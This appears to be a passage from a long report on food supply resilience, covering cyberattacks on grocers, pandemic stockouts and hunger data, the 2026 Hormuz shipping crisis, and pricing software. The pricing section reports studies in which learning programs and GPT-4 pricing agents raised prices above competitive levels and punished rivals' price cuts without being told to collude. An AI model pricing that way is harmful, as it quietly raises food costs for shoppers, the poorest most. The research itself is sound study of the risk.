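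In most of these cases the food survived, but attacks on refrigeration in the autumn of 2026 threatened the food itself. Holland (2026), in *Cyberattack hits French supermarkets*, reported one that affected cooling in French shops, and hundreds of shops were affected, according to a headline on Martin's news site. Weeks later, chains in at least three European countries said that some fridges and freezers had risen above 100°F (38°C), according to CBS News' *More grocery stores in Europe report fridge and freezer temperature spikes* (2026). Chilled food becomes unsafe well below that temperature, so shops cannot sell it even after the computers recover. About half of Britain's food passes through refrigerated storage and transport, and the National Audit Office lists attacks on temperature controls among the main risks to them.

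These incidents are good evidence that a software failure can empty shelves while there is food nearby. They are much weaker evidence about hunger, because a photograph of an empty shelf doesn't show whether anyone ate less. The people most likely to have eaten less are those who couldn't get food from another shop, such as islanders and people who cannot leave home.

### Food that a database cannot confirm

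Alzuhair argues that if a digital system cannot confirm a shipment, nobody can release, insure, sell or legally distribute the food, which "becomes unusable" in practice. He adds that companies are abandoning manual procedures to save money, so staff may not know how to override the system when it fails.

Part of this is plausible. A warehouse database records where each pallet is, which batch it came from, when it expires and which shop it is for. In a large automated warehouse, people may not be able to find or reach a pallet without the software. The records also protect shoppers. A manager who cannot identify a recalled batch of chicken has good reason to hold back all the chicken.

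But "unusable" is too strong for most of what happened. Morrisons kept working by hand, and Ahold Delhaize kept its shops open. They had lost information about orders, stock and prices, which made food slower and more expensive to move. Alzuhair gives no example of an insurer or a law preventing the sale of sound food because a database was down. The claim fits best where only a machine can reach the pallet or where the missing record is needed to show that the food is safe.

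Alzuhair also describes a scenario in which approval systems freeze, loaded trucks wait because their release codes fail, and digital records stop matching the stock on the shelves. After about 72 hours, staff have to take over, but the paper procedures no longer exist. He calls this a stress test, not a prediction, and the incidents don't establish its timetable. Several lasted well beyond 72 hours without a general breakdown of food supply. But each left most other companies working, so they don't rule out something worse if many companies lost their systems at the same time.

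### Several chains with one forecaster

A shared vendor could also increase the chains' combined forecast error while its software is running normally and making each chain's forecast more accurate. Suppose five chains forecast demand, each with an error that has a standard deviation of 100 pallets. If their errors are independent, the combined error has a standard deviation of √5 × 100, or about 224 pallets. All five then buy the same forecasting service, which cuts each chain's standard deviation to 50. If the service makes the same error for all of them at the same time, the combined standard deviation rises to 5 × 50 = 250 pallets.

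Each chain's forecast error and safety stock are now half as large, but the total error for the country is slightly larger. Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. In this example, the total error rises only if the correlation between any two chains' errors is above 0.75. A vendor usually fits its model to each client's own sales, which should keep the correlation lower, and when the correlation is moderate, the country benefits from the better forecasts.

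Shared errors also make a second shop less useful as a backup. If two shops each run out of bread on one day in ten, independently of each other, both will be out on one day in 100. If the same faulty forecast causes both shortages, both will be out on one day in ten. Suppliers would have trouble too, because five chains would raise or cut their orders at the same time.

No incident described here involved a forecasting error of this kind. The Blue Yonder failure is evidence that one vendor can disrupt competing chains at once, but everyone affected knew something had broken. A forecast that is 10% too low for every client looks normal until the shelves empty, and managers who compare theirs with a rival's may be reassured to find them similar. Buying from different vendors would not always help. In the typhoon experiment described earlier, three of four language models, from two companies,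 ordered too much after the same warning.

### Working by hand

The most useful precaution in these incidents was an ordinary one. Companies kept their shops open while they isolated and repaired the other systems, so people could still buy what was there. Manual work then slowed the rate at which the shelves emptied. If a shop has d days of stock, customers buy s times the normal amount, and a warehouse working by hand delivers a share m of normal volume, the stock lasts

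d ÷ (s − m) days.

A shop with three days of stock will be empty after three days if customers buy normally and no deliveries arrive. If staff working on paper can deliver 75% of the usual volume, the stock lasts 12 days, as long as the interruption to Albert Heijn's home deliveries. But if worried customers also buy 20% more than usual, it lasts less than seven days. The formula does not distinguish between products, so some will sell out sooner than these estimates.

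A chain could measure m before an emergency by switching off a warehouse's planning software for one quiet night and seeing how much its staff can ship using a printed stock list and last week's orders. Staff would probably do better with a short list of basic foods than with the full range. Alzuhair recommends regular practice of this sort, which is cheap compared with running a second warehouse. Practice would do little for a warehouse where only robots can reach the racks, so the chain would need to arrange deliveries from another site.

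British government exercises have not filled this gap. The last national exercise to test a severe disruption of food supply was in 2023. Lang and colleagues identify a three-day exercise in March 2023, Mighty Oak, which simulated a nationwide power cut. The National Audit Office reports that the 2023 exercise showed that many government plans were inadequate and led to a recommendation for detailed plans in several sectors, including food. Defra decided that a full food plan would cost too much for the level of risk and is writing a more basic one.

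Most of Defra's own exercises have left out food businesses, and those businesses have not seen its general plan for disruptions. The department expanded its food resilience team from 6.5 to 16.5 full-time posts in May 2026. It still has no power to order a company to act in an emergency, so any national plan to move food by hand would depend on the supermarkets agreeing to it beforehand.

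## How food supply held up in the pandemic and later shocks

The Covid-19 pandemic tested lean food supply chains harder than any cyberattack, because it disrupted farms, factories, shops and incomes in many countries at once. If thin stocks and automatic ordering were enough to cause hunger in rich countries, it should have jumped there in the spring of 2020, when shelves were emptiest.

### Missing products in seven countries

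Cavallo and Kryvtsov (2022), in *What Can Stockouts Tell Us About Inflation?*, tracked shortages through the websites of 70 large retailers in the United States, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan and Spain. All the retailers also had physical shops. The data cover almost two million products and record each day, up to January 2022, whether a product was listed and whether the retailer had marked it out of stock.

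Cavallo and Kryvtsov calculate total stockouts by adding two rates. The temporary stockout rate is the share of listed products marked out of stock. The permanent rate is the percentage fall in the number of listed products since January 2020. If a shop listed 10,000 products in January 2020 and 7,000 in May, with 1,400 of those 7,000 marked out of stock, its temporary rate would be 20%, its permanent rate 30% and its total 50%.

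Across all consumer goods in the United States, total stockouts rose from about 10% in 2019 to over 45% in early May 2020. Temporary stockouts rose from 10% to 20% in March 2020 and were back to normal by November. The rise in discontinued products lasted longer. About 30% of products had been discontinued by the end of April 2020, and after a partial recovery that share peaked again in May 2021. Total stockouts were still around 20% in January 2022. Temporary stockouts also rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points in China and Europe, but China and Japan had no significant rise in discontinued products.

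Food did worse than any other category. In May 2020, total stockouts of food and drink in the United States were more than 60 points above their January level, compared with 23 points for furnishings and household goods. In early 2022 they were still more than 30 points above that level, although household and health products had fully recovered by then.

These figures count distinct products, though, rather than the amount of food. A pasta maker that drops 12 of its 20 shapes to keep its machines running without pauses has discontinued 60% of its products, but it may be making more pasta than before. Shoppers have less choice but can still buy pasta. The data are therefore strong evidence that supply was disrupted, but they don't reliably measure how much less food people could buy.

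Shortages also raised prices. Cavallo and Kryvtsov estimate that when the temporary stockout rate in a product category unexpectedly doubled from 10% to 20%, the category's annual inflation rate rose by 1.6 points. The effect peaked after about a month and faded after about three. An extra 1.6 points of annual inflation for three months raises prices by at most 0.4%, or 40 cents on a $100 grocery bill. Prices in categories that relied heavily on imports rose more and stayed higher.

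### Food packed for restaurants

Much of the early trouble came from people eating the same food in a different place. Americans normally get about a third of their calories from restaurants, canteens and other places outside the home. If a is that share and f is the fraction of it that suddenly stops, grocery demand rises by

a × f ÷ (1 − a).

With a = 1/3 and f = 1/2, it rises by 25%, although nobody is eating more. Families who also stocked up pushed it higher.

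Suppliers could not simply send shops the food that restaurants no longer wanted. A dairy that served schools and cafés filled half-pint cartons and large bags for dispensers, but had no machine for gallon jugs. Flour mills had grain but too few small bags. Egg processors had liquid egg in containers made for bakeries. Food packed for restaurant kitchens may also lack the barcode a till needs and the nutrition label the law requires on a retail pack. Even a dairy with the right machine needed jugs, labels, a supermarket willing to buy from it and trucks going to that supermarket's warehouses.

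Cows kept producing milk, and raw milk lasts only a few days. In April 2020, the largest American dairy cooperative estimated that farmers were pouring away up to 3.7 million gallons (14 million liters) a day, while some supermarkets limited how much milk each customer could buy. Regulators relaxed labeling rules within weeks, but this helped with eggs and flour more than with milk because it did not add capacity to fill jugs.

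Disease control caused the switch in demand, but efficiency made it harder to handle. A packing line that fills only one kind of container is cheaper to run than one that can change over, and in normal years nobody needs the flexibility. Larger safety stocks in shops would have covered the first days of the rush, but they would not have helped the dairy, which had too much milk.

### Meat plants and culled animals

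In April 2020, coronavirus spread quickly among workers in American meat plants, who stand close together in cold, loud rooms. Some plants closed for days or weeks, and others slowed down because staff were ill or managers spaced workers further apart. One of the first large plants to close was a Smithfield plant in South Dakota that produced 4–5% of the country's pork.

When a plant closes, pig farmers soon face a crisis. The pigs due for slaughter in April had been conceived about ten months earlier, and younger pigs already needed the barn space. If a farm sends 1,000 pigs a week and the plant can take only 600, the farm has 2,000 extra pigs after five weeks. Each gains about two pounds (0.9 kg) a day, so those that have waited longest are some 70 pounds overweight and may be too big for the plant's equipment. Farmers changed the feed to slow the pigs' growth and sold what they could to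 small butchers, but some ran out of room and killed healthy pigs that never became food. Cattle can be kept longer, so beef producers culled much less.

Meat plants slaughtered far fewer animals than usual, so wholesale beef prices rose sharply while farmers had trouble selling their cattle. Retail beef prices rose 10.8% in May alone.

The virus closed the plants, and the industry's structure determined how much damage each closure did. Large plants produce meat cheaply, but an outbreak at one can cut national output by several percent, and farms that time each batch of pigs to a booked slaughter date have nowhere to keep the pigs if that date is missed. Smaller plants would have spread the risk without removing it, because their workers would have caught the virus too. The disruption was short, with most capacity back by mid-June. In 2020, the United States produced slightly more pork than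 in 2019 and about the same amount of beef.

### When past sales stopped predicting demand

Ordering software made the first weeks worse, because it learns from past sales and nothing in those sales resembled March 2020. A common method, exponential smoothing, updates the forecast each day by

new forecast = α × today's sales + (1 − α) × old forecast

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest day. Suppose a store normally sells 100 packs of pasta a day. Customers then want 200 a day for a week, and afterwards only 60 because their cupboards are full. Assume for simplicity that the software sees all of this demand, even when the shelf is empty.

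With α = 0.2, the forecast climbs to 136 by the third day and 174 by the seventh. If the store orders exactly what it forecasts, it is about 395 packs short over the week. On the eighth day, the forecast is 179 but sales are only 60. The forecast started at half of demand and is now three times demand, so the supplier gets a rush of orders just as customers buy less.

With α = 0.6, the store is short by only about 166 packs and recovers faster when demand falls. But this setting forecasts less accurately in ordinary weeks, because random daily variation makes its forecast fluctuate about twice as much as the slower setting's. A chain that tuned its software on several quiet years would have had good reason to choose the slower setting.

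Machine-learning models had the same weakness because they were trained on records from several quiet years, which contained no national rush to the shops. Retraining a model on only the latest few weeks of data has a similar effect to raising α, and it also makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary times. Planners also overrode their systems by hand, rationed popular products and ordered fewer varieties.

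No one knows how much food shoppers went without because of bad forecasts. A supermarket with a perfect forecast would have known to order 25% more flour, but the mill would still have been short of small bags. Forecasting errors probably mattered most in the first two or three weeks and in the over-ordering that followed, while packaging shortages and worker illness better explain the gaps that lasted into May.

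### American hunger from 2019 to 2023

The table combines household figures from the USDA Economic Research Service with Cavallo and Kryvtsov's data on missing food products. Very low food security is the more severe range of food insecurity, in which people eat less or skip meals.

| Year | Food-insecure households | Very low food security | Food stockouts compared with January 2020 | Aid and food prices |
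|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10.5% | 4.1% | – | Normal |
| 2020 | 10.5% | 3.9% | Over 60 points higher in May | Extra unemployment pay, stimulus payments, larger food benefits |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 3.8% | Still well above normal | Monthly payments to parents from July to December |
| 2022 | 12.8% | 5.1% | Over 30 points higher in January | Payments to parents over; food prices up 12% in the year to June |
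| 2023 | 13.5% | 5.1% | No data | Last emergency food benefits end; prices 24% above February 2020 by December |

Food insecurity rose in 2022 and 2023, not in the year when store shelves were emptiest. By 2023, 18 million households were food insecure, 4.2 million more than in 2020. The rate was 13.7% in 2024, the last year before the government ended the survey.

In 2008, during an earlier recession, food insecurity jumped from 11.1% to 14.6% as people lost jobs and food prices rose, even though shops were full. The rate did not change in 2020, when unemployment went higher than it did in that recession and shops were short of many products.

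The USDA survey measures only hardship caused by a lack of money, so it cannot by itself rule out supply problems as another cause. The Census Bureau's pandemic surveys partly fill this gap. Roughly four in five adults whose households lacked enough to eat said they couldn't afford more food. Some of them also had trouble getting to shops or finding what they wanted, so shortages added to hardship, but lack of money was the main problem.

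### What income support did

The best evidence that government aid held hunger down in 2020 concerns unemployment insurance. *Association Between Receipt of Unemployment Insurance and Food Insecurity* follows people who had lost work, and compares changes among those who began receiving benefits with changes among those who were not receiving them. Receiving benefits was associated with a 4.3-percentage-point fall in food insecurity, about a third of the average rate of 12.3%, and a larger fall in the share of people eating less. People who got benefits early may have differed in other ways from those still waiting, but comparing changes over time removes any differences that were constant.

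The same study found no clear effect from stimulus payments or from SNAP, the main American food benefit, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't help. The estimate for SNAP was a fall of half a point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 2.8, so a substantial benefit is still possible. *Food security among SNAP participants 2019 to 2021* reports that the average SNAP payment rose by 19% in 2020, to about $155 per person per month, and that officials relaxed some eligibility rules.

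A study of later aid also suggests that money mattered. In 2021, the government paid a tax credit for children in monthly installments. *Association between Child Tax Credit advance payments and food insufficiency* compares households with and without children, all of which had suffered an economic shock. Only those with children could get the payments, which were associated with a 3.5-percentage-point fall in the share of families short of food.

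The emergency SNAP payments had topped up a modest benefit, which averaged about $240 a month per household before the pandemic. *Associations Between Ending Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Emergency Allotments and Food Insufficiency* (Richterman, Roberto and Thirumurthy, 2023) states that the size of the benefit had limited how far it could reduce food insecurity. States ended the emergency payments at different times, the last in 2023, when food was still much more expensive than before the pandemic.

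Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in food insecurity after 2021 came from lost aid and how much from prices. AEI's *Household Food Insecurity Rises Again* (2024), from a conservative think tank, attributes the rise to inflation, especially for households that earn too much to qualify for aid programs. That is plausible, but many of those households also lost support when stimulus payments and the child credit ended. CBPP, a left-leaning institute, points out that a permanent 21% increase in maximum SNAP benefits from October 2021 probably kept food insecurity from rising further, and that wages for low-paid workers grew faster than prices in 2023. The USDA Economic Research Service reports the trend without analyzing its causes. The dispute matters more for policy than for whether shops had enough food, since higher prices and lower aid both reduce how much food a family can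 buy.

### Lockdown in India

India's national lockdown, which began in March 2020, closed most workplaces and stopped trains and buses. Many day laborers lost their income and could not easily travel home. Cavallo and Kryvtsov cite Mahajan and Tomar (2021), who found evidence of disruption in India's food supply chains. A family could therefore have less money for food and less food to choose from at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any hunger came from lost income and how much from reduced supply.

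The American evidence is clearer, and it fits Sen's entitlement theory better than the view that hunger follows from a shortage of food. Food insecurity changed with incomes, aid and prices rather than with empty shelves. Supply still matters in this theory, because trouble in factories and ports raises prices, which reduces what a wage can buy. Cavallo and Kryvtsov's estimate of the direct effect of stockouts on prices is tiny compared with a 24% rise in food prices. Rising labor, transport and ingredient costs were probably much more important, and lean supply may have contributed to them in ways nobody has measured.

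The pandemic therefore gives little evidence that lean supply by itself causes mass hunger in a rich country. But this is less reassuring than it looks, because governments spent trillions of dollars on support, total food production held up, and most factories reopened within weeks.

### The Gulf shipping crisis of 2026

In February 2026, the war between Iran, the United States and Israel closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The Gulf states import most of their food and export much of the world's fuel and fertilizer, so the closure threatened their own food supplies immediately and other countries' harvests later. S&P Global's *Strait of Hormuz closure may trigger 'severe' food price crisis* (2026) reports that about 30% of the world's exports of urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, normally pass through the strait.

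Food kept arriving in the Gulf after the Strait of Hormuz closed. Iman Adeinat, a logistics academic in Qatar, said in *Qatar supply chain braving the odds amid Hormuz crisis* (Alagos, 2026) that within days of the closure, goods were coming by road through Saudi Arabia and through ports in Oman and on the Red Sea, while Qatar drew on its reserves. After six months, essential goods were still on the shelves. She credits steps Qatar took almost a decade ago, including expanding its port, setting up dairy farms and buying from a wider range of suppliers.

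*'We made our own supply chain'* (Christou, 2026) reports that companies in the United Arab Emirates rerouted trade and chartered their own ships. *How UAE food supplies stayed moving during shipping disruption* (Dayanand, 2026) credits one supplier's success to larger grain stocks, rerouted containers and technology. Nobody has separated the effects of these measures, but new routes take time to arrange, and stocks feed people in the meantime. Supermarkets there still reported higher freight costs, and shoppers faced higher prices, according to *'No overnight reset'* (Gillett, 2026).

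World food prices have risen less than officials feared. In April, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2026) warned of a dangerous spike in food price inflation later in the year. In November, its index of international food prices was 5.4% higher than a year earlier but had fallen for two months in a row. It was also 17.6% below its March 2022 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026). Ample grain supplies kept prices fairly stable at the start of the crisis, and FAO expects the 2026 cereal harvest to be only 1.7% smaller than the year before. Rice is the main exception, with prices up 4.8% in November alone.

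It is too early to call the warning wrong. A fertilizer shortage at planting reduces the harvest months later, and in May FAO warned of a severe crisis within six to 12 months, or as late as May 2027. CFR's *The Clock Is Ticking* explains that farmers must either use less fertilizer and accept lower yields, switch crops, or pay much more. FAO reports that high costs are already discouraging farmers from planting more wheat, and that South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10%, partly because of weather risks. Geo News' *Failure to activate Hormuz fertiliser plan could trigger food crisis* (2026) reports that a UN-backed plan to let fertilizer ships through could start seven to ten days after the United States and Iran agreed to it. In mid-November the UN was still urging them to allow the shipments.

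Poor countries have fared much worse than the Gulf states. Kossaify's *Attacks on grain ships, Hormuz crisis drive hunger in Yemen and Sudan* (2026) reports that the head of the World Food Programme told the UN Security Council in November that "grain is available but it is not reaching the people who need it". He was speaking about attacks on grain ships as well as the strait, and warned that 10 million tonnes of Russian and Ukrainian wheat might not reach world markets this year. AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) gives a UN projection that fertilizer shortages could push 45 million people into severe food insecurity. The wars in Yemen and Sudan make it hard to say how much of the present hunger there comes from disrupted shipping. Still, Qatar kept its shops stocked after losing its main sea route, largely because it could pay for other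 routes and had already paid for reserves.

### Whether companies kept larger stocks

In McKinsey's 2022 survey *Taking the pulse of shifting supply chains*, 80% of respondents had raised their inventories during 2021, the second year of the pandemic. Two years later, McKinsey's *Supply chain inventory inertia* reported that 46% of 88 respondents expected to shrink or drop their extra stocks over the following three years, while 47% expected to keep their stocks level and 7% to add more. McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* reports that companies had been slowly reducing their extra stocks for three years, many of them to free up cash, although some stockpiled goods ahead of new American tariffs.

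Evidence from 2026 conflicts is mixed on whether companies are holding more stock. Allianz's *Cash at risk* argues that companies worldwide are moving from just-in-time to "just-in-case" supply. It finds that in the past four years they have taken about four days longer than before 2020 to turn spending into cash from sales, mostly because of larger inventories. DW cites a software company's index in which stockpiling by factories reached a three-year high in March. But *Supply Shock Sapping Inventories* (O'Trakoun, 2026) shows that American manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers all held less stock relative to their sales in March than six months earlier.

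Both can be true, since the Allianz figures are global and the industries that added the most stock included car parts and metals. None of these sources reports on food separately, so whether grocers kept their pandemic buffers is unknown. For American retailers as a whole, stocks began to fall relative to sales only after the war started. Spare stock is meant to be used in a crisis, but shops that have not yet replaced it will have less to fall back on if the 2027 harvest is poor.

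## Pricing algorithms and the cost of food

Food insecurity in the United States during the pandemic years followed incomes and prices more closely than it followed empty shelves. Software that raises food prices could therefore do more harm than software that lets a shelf run out, even if every shop stays stocked.

### How a price rise reduces what people eat

If a household spends a share w of its income on food and food prices rise by a proportion g, the same food costs it an extra w × g of its income. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the poorest fifth of American households spent about 33% of their after-tax income on food in 2023, and the richest fifth about 8%. At those shares, a 10% rise in food prices would take about 3.3% of income from the poorest fifth and about 0.8% from the richest.

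Suppose a family spends $800 a month on food. If food prices rise 10%, the same groceries cost $880. If rent, heating and debts leave only $30 to cover the increase, the family has to save the other $50 on food. It can switch to cheaper brands or buy less meat and fruit. If it already buys the cheapest of everything, it has to buy about 6% less, which is nearly two days' food a month.

When crop prices rise, some families' food costs go up more than others'. If wheat makes up 10% of the price of a supermarket loaf, a 50% rise in the wheat price adds 5% to the price of the loaf. Someone who buys grain at a market and grinds it at home may pay almost 50% more. Shops' pricing software mostly affects the retailer's margin over what it paid for the food, rather than the cost of the crop.

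### Why prices jump when stocks run out

The economic theory of storage explains why the price of a staple crop can stay calm for years and then double. Let P be today's price, E(P′) the price traders expect after the next harvest, r the interest rate over that time and k the cost of storing a tonne. As long as traders hold stocks,

P + k = E(P′) ÷ (1 + r).

If traders expect the price of grain to rise by more than the cost of storing it, they gain by buying grain now and storing it, which pushes today's price up. If they expect a smaller rise, they sell from their stocks, which brings today's price down. Traders can't draw on next year's harvest, so once their stocks run out, the price has to rise until people consume less.

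When a staple food is scarce, its price may have to rise steeply to bring consumption down to the available supply, because people are reluctant to cut back on staples. Suppose each 1% increase in price reduces consumption by 0.2%, and a harvest falls 5% short. If stocks cover four-fifths of the gap, consumption has to fall by 1% and the price rises by about 5%. Without stocks, consumption has to fall by 5% and the price rises by about 29%. Richer people barely change how much bread or rice they eat, so much of the cut comes from livestock feed and the meals of the poor. In practice, prices start to jump before stocks reach zero because mills and ships always need some grain in transit.

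Ordering software does little to destabilize grain prices when it trims stocks in shops. A chain that cuts its stock from four days to two removes about half a percent of a year's consumption, which is small compared with world stocks of the main crops. Farmers, traders, millers and governments hold most of the stocks that steady grain prices. Supermarkets also differ from grain markets in that they often keep prices unchanged during a shortage and let shelves empty.

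### Software that learns not to undercut

Competing shops keep prices down by undercutting each other. Suppose two grocers each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $1,400 a day. Compared with keeping its price high, it gains $400 a day until its rival matches the cut, then loses $400 a day while both prices stay low. If the rival takes a week to react, undercutting is profitable as long as both prices then stay low for less than a week. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the threat of slightly more than an hour of low prices is enough to deter undercutting.

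Companies that agree on such a scheme break the law in most countries, but software might arrive at one without any agreement. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) quotes the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who warn that programs could learn to do this "without human intervention, oversight, or even knowledge".

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested the idea in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program kept a score for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round it updated the score of the price it had just used:

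new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α is how fast the program learns and δ is how much weight it gives to future profit. Because the score includes profit from later rounds, a price that provokes a costly reaction from the rival gets a low score. The programs started by trying prices at random and gradually settled on the ones that scored best.

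Two such programs usually ended up earning 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds. Nobody had programmed them to punish price cuts. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers. The programs also usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 365,000 rounds would take a thousand years, so a real company would have to train its program in a simulation and hope that its real rivals behaved like the simulated ones.

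Language models do not need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, set prices in a similar market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. A manager could therefore raise prices by accident by telling an agent to protect long-term profit.

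Pricing algorithms can lead to high prices even if they do not learn. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. In their model, simple programs that follow rivals' prices can raise the general price level while each company is still competing. A slow company gains little from a price cut if it knows that a faster rival will respond at once.

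People may disrupt collusion between pricing algorithms, however. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Many did, but they often overrode it or undercut the prices of those who had adopted it, which discouraged others from using it. The researchers found only limited evidence that the algorithm led to collusion. They note that the danger could be greater outside the experiment, since real companies would adopt such software more readily if they believed it raised profits.

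### Gas stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from gasoline. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German gas stations, which could buy AI pricing software starting in about 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method. The researchers looked at four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week in which a station's behavior changed most. If at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017,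 when vendors were advertising the software widely.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy software and raise margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrument, a factor that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its margins. Their instrument was the adoption decision of the brand's headquarters, which may help stations pay for new technology. They could not observe that decision either, so they estimated it from the share of the brand's stations that had adopted.

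Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Adopters in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely helped stations predict demand, those without competitors should have gained as well.

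The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated the two increases at 9% and 28%. The instrument would also produce biased estimates if a brand changed other parts of its pricing when it introduced the software. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any company in the study.

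Gasoline is also an unusually easy product for such software. Each station sells a few standard fuels, and German law requires it to publish its prices, so programs can track every rival's prices and collect plenty of training data. A supermarket sells tens of thousands of products, runs promotions that its suppliers plan months ahead, and competes for the whole weekly shop. Rivals would have trouble telling a price war from an ordinary discount. But grocers increasingly post their prices online, and a few chains dominate many areas. Food companies can also collude without software. In 2023, a Canadian court fined the bakery company Canada Bread C$50 million for fixing the price of bread.

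If the effect carried over to groceries, it would matter more there. If a station's margin is 8 cents on a liter that sells for €1.40, a 15% higher margin adds 1.2 cents, less than 1% of the price. If a grocer's margin is a quarter of the shelf price, the same 15% adds 3.75% to the price, and a 40% higher margin adds 10%. A family that spends a third of its income on food would lose 1.25% of its income to the smaller increase and 3.3% to the larger. People in towns with only one shop would probably be spared, because the effect comes from rival shops competing less.

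Regulators have few ways to respond. Clark and Ershov write that a company that adopts pricing software on its own, without communicating with rivals, breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions. They suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. Such testing is possible because software's rules are written down, unlike a manager's.

### Prices that change by the hour

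Electronic shelf labels let a shop change its prices from a central computer. According to a 2025 Associated Press report in Newsday, Walmart staff used to need two days to replace the paper labels in a typical store and now need a few minutes to update prices. Some American politicians fear that grocers will use electronic labels for surge pricing, charging more when demand is high, as ride-hailing apps do. At the time of the report, 5–10% of American supermarkets had such labels, compared with 80% in Europe.

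Three economists, Sanders, Stamatopoulos and Bray, tested whether electronic shelf labels had led to surge pricing at one unnamed American supermarket chain. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* describes the data, more than 180 million observations from 114 stores in four states that installed the labels between October 2022 and mid-2024. The researchers looked for short-lived price rises that nothing else explained. Before the labels, 0.005% of products had such a rise on any given day. Afterwards, the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points, which in a store with 100,000 products is a change from 5 products a day to 5.6. Discounts became slightly more common.

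Stamatopoulos, in *Digital Shelf Labels*, gives two reasons why grocers would hold back from changing prices hour by hour. They want customers to return every week, so it makes no sense to annoy them for a quick gain. They also find it very hard to measure how customers respond to a price, which makes such pricing technically difficult.

The result is strong evidence that labels did not bring surge pricing to this chain. Price changes there usually applied to the whole chain, so the labels had not changed how it made decisions. The result is weaker evidence about other chains, or about one that installs the labels together with software built to use them. The chain studied also knew that politicians and shoppers were watching. In addition, the test would miss a price increase that became permanent. Maryland already limits the price of essential goods during a state of emergency, when a surge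 would do the most damage.

Quick price changes have clearer benefits for food that is about to expire. Suppose a shop has 20 cartons of milk on their last day. At $2 it sells 12, takes in $24 and throws away eight. At $1.40 it sells 19, takes in $26.60 and throws away one. The shop earns more, and customers get seven more cartons and pay less for each.

UC San Diego's *Dynamic pricing could cut greenhouse gas emissions from landfills* (2023) reports an analysis by Sanders in which dynamic pricing reduces a grocery chain's waste by 21% on average and raises its gross margin by 3%. A ban on sending food waste to landfill would cut waste by only 4%, even if it made disposal ten times as expensive. According to UC San Diego, the ban would slightly harm shoppers because stores would stock less and run out more often, while dynamic pricing would make fresh food a little more affordable.

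European grocers already use digital tools to adjust food prices. Texas McCombs' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* describes a British chain that put digital labels on 940 perishable products and then changed prices 54% more often. A second chain, elsewhere in the European Union, combined the labels with barcodes that record expiry dates and changed prices about nine and a half times as often as before. Albert Heijn has tested a tool that recalculates markdowns every 15 minutes, and told the Associated Press that it saves more than 250 tons of food a year.

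Markdowns can also make stockouts rarer, because a store orders more when it loses less on unsold food. In the earlier newsvendor example, a late discount that halves the loss on unsold loaves would raise the store's target from having enough bread on 75% of days to 86%. Stamatopoulos makes a similar point about larger orders. Those who lose out are mainly charities that used to collect the leftovers, and shoppers who cannot wait for the discount or get to the shop in time.

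### The Instacart price tests

An online store can show each customer a different price without the others knowing. In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning think tank, and two partner organizations tested prices on Instacart, a large American grocery delivery platform. In the tests, described in *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), volunteers joined a video call, or in one case met in person, and simultaneously added the same 18 to 20 products from the same store to their online carts. They then sent in screenshots of the prices. The five tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores in four cities. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 submitted complete and correct records.

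About 74% of the products had more than one price, and some had five. Among those products, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Wheat Thins crackers at a Seattle Safeway cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. Total bills differed less, by about 7% on average, because most shoppers got a mix of high and low prices.

The investigation's best-known figure is that the tests could cost a family $1,200 a year. Instacart estimates that a household of four adults spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and 7% of that is about $1,220. This is the gap between a household that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest, and it assumes that the family buys all its food through Instacart. If the platform assigned prices at random each time, the differences would mostly even out over a year. The average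 cost to a family would then depend on whether the tests raised prices overall, which the investigation did not measure.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to the tests at random, used no personal data, and ran the tests for only ten retailers, all of which already charged more online. It also said that most customers saw the standard price. The investigation gives some support to the claim that prices did not depend on personal data. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of the platform, and found only small differences that could be due to chance. With 193 people spread over five shopping lists, they could have missed a modest difference. The tests are evidence that different customers saw different prices, but they do not show surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set prices.

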